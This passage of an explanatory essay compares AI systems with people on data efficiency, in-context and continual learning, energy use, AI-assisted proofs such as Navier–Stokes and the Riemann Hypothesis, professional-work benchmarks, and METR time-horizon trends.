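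Children also take in far more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, for a total of 115 trillion bytes. At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's text comes to 144 trillion bytes, so by this count the child and the model receive nearly the same amount of data. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason that 100 million words are enough for a child to learn language, although touch and conversation may be.

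BabyLM has tested whether pictures and conversation help models learn. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and no entry that learned by interacting with a larger model beat the best entry that learned from text alone. The picture result is weak evidence that sensory input doesn't help, because only one team entered that category in 2025, and the image data the organisers supplied may have limited its performance.

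Children may also do more computation on each word. Choshen and colleagues mention estimates that BabyLM models probably use less computation than a child's brain has available. Making a model larger soon stops helping, because a large model trained on little text starts to memorise it. Gülbahar and colleagues instead passed each word through the same part of a small network 16 times. Trained on 10 million words, this network averaged 46.2% on three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary model. More passes made the results slightly worse, so extra computation accounts for only a small part of the gap so far.

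A 13-year-old knows one or two languages and usually can't write software or explain contract law. Qwen3 learned all of these subjects and many more from its 28 trillion words, so the ratio of 280,000 to one greatly overstates the gap for any single skill. For common grammar the gap may be small, since a model trained on 100 million words scores close to adults. The gap is larger for rare constructions and everyday knowledge, but BabyLM gives no ratio for those.

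### Small systems that start from scratch

Some researchers have tested how much a system can learn from very little data by training small networks only on ARC's grid puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde used about 1,000 puzzles and an hour and a half on one graphics card. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which drafts an answer and then revises it up to 16 times. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) improved on it slightly. CompressARC uses the least data of these. According to ARC Prize, it starts from random parameters for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes.

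| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | – |
| mvakde's network | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Puzzles and altered copies | 45% | 8% |
| Simpler version of that model | Puzzles and altered copies | 50% | 8.3% |

The claim that these models learn from little data needs some qualification. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which turns each puzzle into 1,000 versions by rotating it, reflecting it and swapping its colours. The network learns from these that direction and colour rarely matter, which a person already knows. It also trains on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the answers to those puzzles. The simpler recursive model trained for 100,000 rounds, whereas a person looks at a few examples for a few minutes.

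People also work on the puzzles one at a time. When mvakde's network had to learn each task separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. The 20% is fairer to compare with the 64% that online volunteers averaged on ARC-AGI-1. People still learn these puzzles from less data, but they start with years of experience of objects and shapes.

A system with no training shows how much such prior knowledge can help. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program that searches for a short set of rules that reproduces a puzzle's examples. Built-in pattern detectors for a few basic ideas guide the search. The program solved 13.3% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, more than any network in the table, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Its designers knew what kind of test it would face, whereas humans didn't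 evolve to take such tests. Still, the result supports the idea that a small amount of the right built-in knowledge can replace a lot of data.

### Learning within a task

mvakde concludes that language models are not efficient learners in any way. This may be fair for their training, but it is wrong about what the best models do afterwards. A model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but its internal activity depends on everything in its context, which is the text it can currently read. It can therefore pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

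In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. More recently, GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the typical human tester who succeeded.

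Models seem to need a lot of training text before they can learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not do this reliably. They cite earlier research in which the attention heads needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many words as a child needs to learn a language. Children learn from single examples much sooner. In a 1978 study by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, some three- and four-year-olds began to learn a new colour word after hearing it once or twice.

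### Why a model loses what it has learned

A model normally loses what it learned in its context when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues. Training the model further on what it has just learned could preserve the new knowledge, but this tends to damage what it already knew.

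A network with two parameters can show the problem. Suppose its output is a × x + b × y, and it has learned a = 1 and b = 1, so it outputs 2 when x and y are both 1. Now it has to learn to output 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Training raises a to 3, which makes the new answer right but changes the old one to 3 + 1 = 4. Training on both examples together would have found a = 3 and b = −1, which gets both right. Developers can therefore avoid forgetting by mixing old material with the new, but repeating a large part of the training for every new fact would be far too expensive.

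Researchers have made some progress on continual learning, which means adding knowledge without losing what is already there. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. They then used a model with a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts. This model learned just as much, and its score fell by 11%.

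Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and train on them. The share of questions it could answer without seeing the passage rose from 33% to 47%. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that after further training, a model could regain its old score on familiar items and still be unable to apply the same skill to new names, which is a less obvious kind of loss. These were all small models, so the results don't show that the method would work for a frontier model over months of use.

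Until it does, models have to rely on long contexts and notes. Several models can now read about a million tokens at once, or about 770,000 words. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears that many in about five weeks. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra used 49% fewer tokens when it could keep its reasoning between moves instead of only the notes it chose to write, on the games it solved both ways.

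Astra could also store what it had learned as software. In a separate test where it could run code, it started one maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the guards would go. Notes and programs like these can outlast a session, but the model has to find and reread them each time, and it loses anything it didn't record.

### Cost and energy

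ARC Prize also compared the cost of running Astra with the cost of paying human testers. Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The human testers tried about nine games per session, so their fees came to $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Astra finished nearly every game in the Provider Adapter, while people finished only 42% of their published attempts, all of which were on the easier public games. At that rate, a game finished by a person costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, so Astra was about ten times as expensive per finished game, not 27 times. The model's price also covers hardware and the company's other costs, while the fee mostly pays people for their time. Neither figure includes the cost of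 training the model or raising the person.

Energy is a better basis for comparison, but a figure is available only for the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session, about as much energy as a quarter of a banana contains. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, ARC Prize put the cost at 0.067 cents per game. It gave no electricity figure for Astra. If electricity made up 1% of Astra's $342 cost per game, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, roughly 5,000 times as much as the brain. The 1% is an assumption, and the brain's 20 watts exclude the energy used by the rest of the body, which keeps the brain alive.

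Learning also takes AI far more energy than it takes a person. A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in its first 18 years. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million hours of processor time. At the chips' rated 700 watts, that is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 7,000 times as much as the brain. But a trained model can be copied without repeating the training, while each child has to learn from the start. If more than 7,000 people use the model, its training took less energy per user than one brain uses while growing up.

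## Results on open research problems and professional work

A trained model is useful to most people only if it can produce something they need, such as a proof or a finished report. Evidence about whether it can comes from case reports, which each describe a single achievement, and scored samples, which measure how many tasks in a fixed set a system completes. In medicine, a case report might describe one patient who recovered after taking a new drug. That suggests what the drug can do, but it takes a trial of, say, 500 patients to show how often it works.

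### An 80-year-old problem in geometry

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and 100 points in a ten-by-ten grid give 180. Other arrangements give more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. It would fall below any power of n with an exponent above 1, such as n^1.001, once n is large enough.

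In May 2026, an internal OpenAI reasoning model found arrangements that break this limit. According to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the number of pairs can grow as fast as n^1.014. This is n multiplied by n^0.014, which is only about 1.2 for a million points but keeps growing, reaching about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points.

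Four leading mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, checked the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting for its own sake, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). OpenAI also described the result as autonomous, but it published only an abridged version of the model's chain of thought and chose which result to announce.

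Outside checks matter because an earlier claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but not new mathematics.

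### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations sometimes stop describing them. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

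On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, meaning a case where the fluid stops being smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people steered the work. On 1 September, employees heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others looked for a blow-up.

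Nearly 100 agents soon found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The employees then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars.

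The agents also built on a method that people had invented. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had worked out how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their version needed an outside force that pushed the fluid irregularly, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

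How much the agents found for themselves is also disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a similar result for the Euler equations, which they had found with help from several companies' models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the pair's method, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) frames the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

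GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When TVP World covered the result in September, mathematicians had not yet independently accepted it, but the Lean version gave them good reason to expect it was right.

### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines an even number as twice some whole number. Given the even numbers 2m and 2n, she then has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum. The kernel accepts m + n, because 2(m + n) equals 2m + 2n, but rejects m × n, however persuasive her explanation is. This makes Lean a good check on language models, which can write convincing proofs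 that contain mistakes.

A bad definition can make a valid proof worthless. If someone defined an even number as twice any number, including fractions, then 3 would be even, because it is twice 1.5. A proof checker would still accept a valid proof that used this definition, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement.

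Reviewers also have to look for unproved assumptions. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes basic questions such as whether the code compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof at all.

The kernel could contain a bug. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI attached Lean proofs to ten results in August, all on problems that had been open for at least a decade. Such certificates are strong evidence that a proof is valid, but they don't show whether the theorem is new or who had the ideas behind it,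 and mathematicians still have to judge how important it is.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a function called zeta equals zero.

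On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the work lasted from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced it with transformations applied one after another, and Claude calculated how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. This account comes from Alpöge himself, whose employer floated on the stock market that same week.

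Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The groups also confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already in the shared library. Alpöge and Claude did not write that statement, which greatly reduces the risk of a bad definition.

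Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code independently. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that his records show the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three usual axioms. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him calling the result "a human triumph" because people had built both Lean and the language models.

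The code also proves a generalised hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. This proof appears to have had less scrutiny, because the joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this extension takes three results from outside the code as axioms. To fully verify it, someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

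Mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines within five days, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shortened version and wrote a 265-page guide, still incomplete, with help from three companies' AI models. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the main argument.

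One central idea is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a much simpler case, a whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size. If another argument shows that it is smaller than 1,000, it must be zero.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in early December that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians. Its president says these rules predate AI.

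The proof is also a different kind of result from the earlier ones. In August, Gowers observed that the most notable theorems from language models tended to be examples or counterexamples, according to *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026). The geometry result fits this pattern because the model found arrangements of points that break a supposed limit. So does the Navier–Stokes result, since one flow that blows up is enough to settle the question. But the Riemann Hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, and no example could prove it. A smaller exception came in September, when GPT-6 Astra helped to establish that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 186 apart. Lean FRO, the non-profit behind Lean, lists the theorem.

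These proofs are very strong evidence that AI systems can do mathematics that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to do. They are weaker evidence that the systems can do it alone, since Alpöge guided Claude and OpenAI's employees redirected the agents.

### How often the systems fail

OpenAI's agents tried all six open Millennium problems in September, and the company announced a solution to one. OpenAI took agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so the result isn't a success rate of one in six. OpenAI has also published 722 mathematical manuscripts by its AI, but calculating a success rate from that number would require knowing how many problems the AI attempted.

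GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set on a fixed budget. With so few successes, the model's true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

Even at a 3% success rate, a company that tried 10,000 problems would have about 300 correct proofs to publish. A low rate also doesn't show that the model is worse than mathematicians, who have not solved any of the problems that are still open. A system's score may depend heavily on the budget, since OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes.

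Outside mathematics, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two open-ended research questions about AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the experiment took place in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. It is still informative because the judges knew the questions well, and Kirgis and colleagues published the agents' failures as well as what they did well.

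### Simulated jobs

On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, software, law and finance. It normally allows eight hours per task. In one task, a fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company, and the model has to find the important facts in roughly 2,000 files. According to the business website Under30CEO, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

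Each field counts equally, so a model with two zeros and an overall score of 12% must average about 15% in the other nine. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) by blocking answers. GDPx came out a week before Claude Fable 5.2 and two weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models may score above 12%.

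Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis built another test, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, from 200 tasks based on the work of 83 occupations. An experienced professional would need three to eight hours for each task. In one, the model has to find doors and windows that don't match between the floor plans, cross-sections and outside views of a five-storey building, then prepare a presentation showing the errors. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web) reports that Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.3% and Opus 5.5 with 53%. These differences could be due to chance.

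The 56.6% is the weighted average share of the harder requirements that the model met, not the share of projects it finished. An employer would care a great deal about the share finished, which could vary widely for the same average. If each project had ten such requirements and the model met each independently 56.6% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 0.3% of projects. Failures probably cluster in some projects, which would make the true figure higher. At the other extreme, the model could meet all the requirements in about 57% of projects and none in the rest.

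Another AI system did the grading and agreed with human specialists on 96.2% of individual judgements in a sample of 50 tasks, so grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the missing 43 points. Poor vision may explain some of them. When the researchers removed Carbon's tool for viewing images directly, its score fell by about six points and it read 85% more tokens. Carbon recovered some of the information by writing programs to analyse the pictures.

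The Remote Labor Index, an older test, has a stricter standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. A project counts as done only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Developers have since replaced those agents several times, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026.

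### Why a system can prove theorems and fail at an analyst's job

The biggest difference is probably that a computer can check a proof. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and the proof checker Lean will identify it. The system can also write 500 reports advising a fund on whether to buy a snack company, but no program can pick out the good one, so the fund would have little idea which to trust.

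A checker also stops errors from building up. A single false step could ruin a proof of 17 million lines, and nobody would trust a language model to write that much without a mistake. Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can correct them and carry on. Without such a check, a model that misreads a loan agreement in the first hour of the snack company task may base the next seven hours of work on the mistake.

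Training adds to the advantage, because reinforcement learning is harder to use where correctness is less clear-cut than in mathematics or code, as TechSpot notes. Experts often disagree about what good professional work is. On part of GDPval, an earlier OpenAI test of office work, human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, according to SemiAnalysis. A company that trained a model on such judgements would sometimes reward it for the wrong thing.

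A mathematical problem also comes with nearly everything needed to understand it. The question about points one unit apart can be stated in one sentence. GDPval's prompts also include all the necessary details, but in GDPx the model has to find them. If the 2,000 files in the snack company task average 1,000 words, they come to two million words, more than twice what a leading model can read at once. The model has to decide which files to open before it knows what is in them, then remember or write down what matters.

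An analyst's goal is also often unclear. A manager who asks whether a deal "looks all right" may be worried about debt, a lawsuit or the founder leaving. An experienced analyst either knows from earlier deals which risk the manager cares about or asks. A model without that history has to guess, and it may write a careful report about the wrong risk.

These explanations are plausible, but researchers have not measured how much each contributes, and GDPx tasks differ from mathematical problems in several of these ways at once. The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit the explanation about checking, because an agent can test whether its code runs but cannot similarly test whether its conclusions are sound. A useful experiment would give models the same GDPx deal with the relevant pages already selected, and then again with the manager's concerns spelled out. If scores rose sharply in the first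 case, the main obstacle would be finding the information, whereas a rise only in the second would point to knowing what the manager wanted.

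## Measured trends and what could sustain or stop them

A benchmark score describes one model at one time, so to find out whether AI systems are catching up with people, researchers put models from different years on a common scale and measure how fast the scores rise. The best-known scale is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

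### From timed tasks to a curve

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, developed the measure. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people successfully finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task is 60 minutes long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

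AI agents then attempt each task six to eight times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length counts as the same step, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

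On METR's 2025 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve, which has the formula:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of t minutes, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p). At 27 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long, or 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.405. Each doubling in task length therefore divides the odds by 1.5.

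| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 h 38 min | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 4 h 49 min | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 h 25 min | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 27 min | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 7 min | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 7 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |

The estimate in the last row is too uncertain to take literally, because it extrapolates the curve far from the two points that determine it, and a few faulty tasks would badly distort it. For example, if one task in 50 were impossible, no model could succeed 99% of the time at any length. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

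The estimated 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human. With the same 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes, nearly 40 times as long as the earlier estimate. But this curve would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 93 minutes instead of 27, so it fits that model badly.

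A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's human testers see each task for the first time, as a freelancer would, and an employee who already knew the project would need less time. A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours on the 2025 tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, just as failures on Google's easy questions were concentrated on particular questions.

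### How fast the horizon has grown

METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results, followed by a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
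| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

People quote at least three doubling times for this series: seven months, four months and 89 days. All three come from the same METR project and differ mainly in the year the trend line starts.

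| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Trends measured over shorter periods are more relevant to the present but rest on fewer models, so one unusual release can shift them a lot. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new task collection lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper.

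Still, the change of tasks does not explain all the acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the old tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days before that. He had thought a model might reach an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 fell well short. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

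Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data on the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 look more impressive than it was.

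The growth since then avoids that problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold in just under a year, doubling roughly every 14 weeks. However, Opus 4.6's confidence interval alone is consistent with doubling times from eight to 21 weeks. Much of the 2025 trend also rested on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where that year's best models were improving.

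In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less (METR, 2026). If horizons double every four months, a 20% reduction equals only about five or six weeks of progress.

The more serious problem is a shortage of hard tasks, because METR cannot locate a model's 50% point if the model completes nearly every task. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. One of the method's main developers had already complained in January that people overstated its precision (METR, 2026).

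METR responded on 20 November with new results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from public models on tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement.

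### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of task than METR does. The difficulty in building such an index is that no single benchmark suits every model. GPT-4 would score almost nothing on the hardest current tests, while the newest models get nearly full marks on the old ones. Epoch AI links them through models that have taken several tests, much as an exam board can compare two papers through pupils who sat both. Each model gets an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s:

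expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

With a steepness of 0.1, for example, a model at 140 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 150. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best models have gained about 14 to 15 points a year on the index since 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This rate agrees with METR's middle estimate, but the agreement is not independent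 because the rule comes from models METR had tested.

Neither scale has units that always represent the same amount of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts them with a thermometer, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A five-point gain on Epoch's index could be a small increase in ability at one part of the scale and a large one at another. The index can show that one model is better than another, but a straight line on it does not prove that ability is growing steadily.

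### The same curve on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its staff give them, for two ranges of task length. We can estimate horizons for real work by taking the midpoints of these ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fitting METR's curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
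| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but not much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are rough because two rounded percentages determine each curve and the 80% points lie far below the measured range. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

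Something similar happened on METR's tests the year before. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Three months later, Opus 4.5 doubled the 50% figure but added only two minutes at 80%. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates over the whole series, so the reliability gap does narrow, though unevenly.

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible tasks. METR's chart puts Mythos Preview at about four hours. Naam calculates that horizons inferred from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI.

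Part of this difference comes from how people estimate task length. Someone who knows the code may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time could be well over two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a threefold difference, most likely because of messy instructions and results that no program can check. Naam is right that the charts are a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in an office. His stronger claim, that improvement is much slower than the charts suggest, holds at 80% but much less clearly at 50%.

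### Computation, algorithms and longer answers

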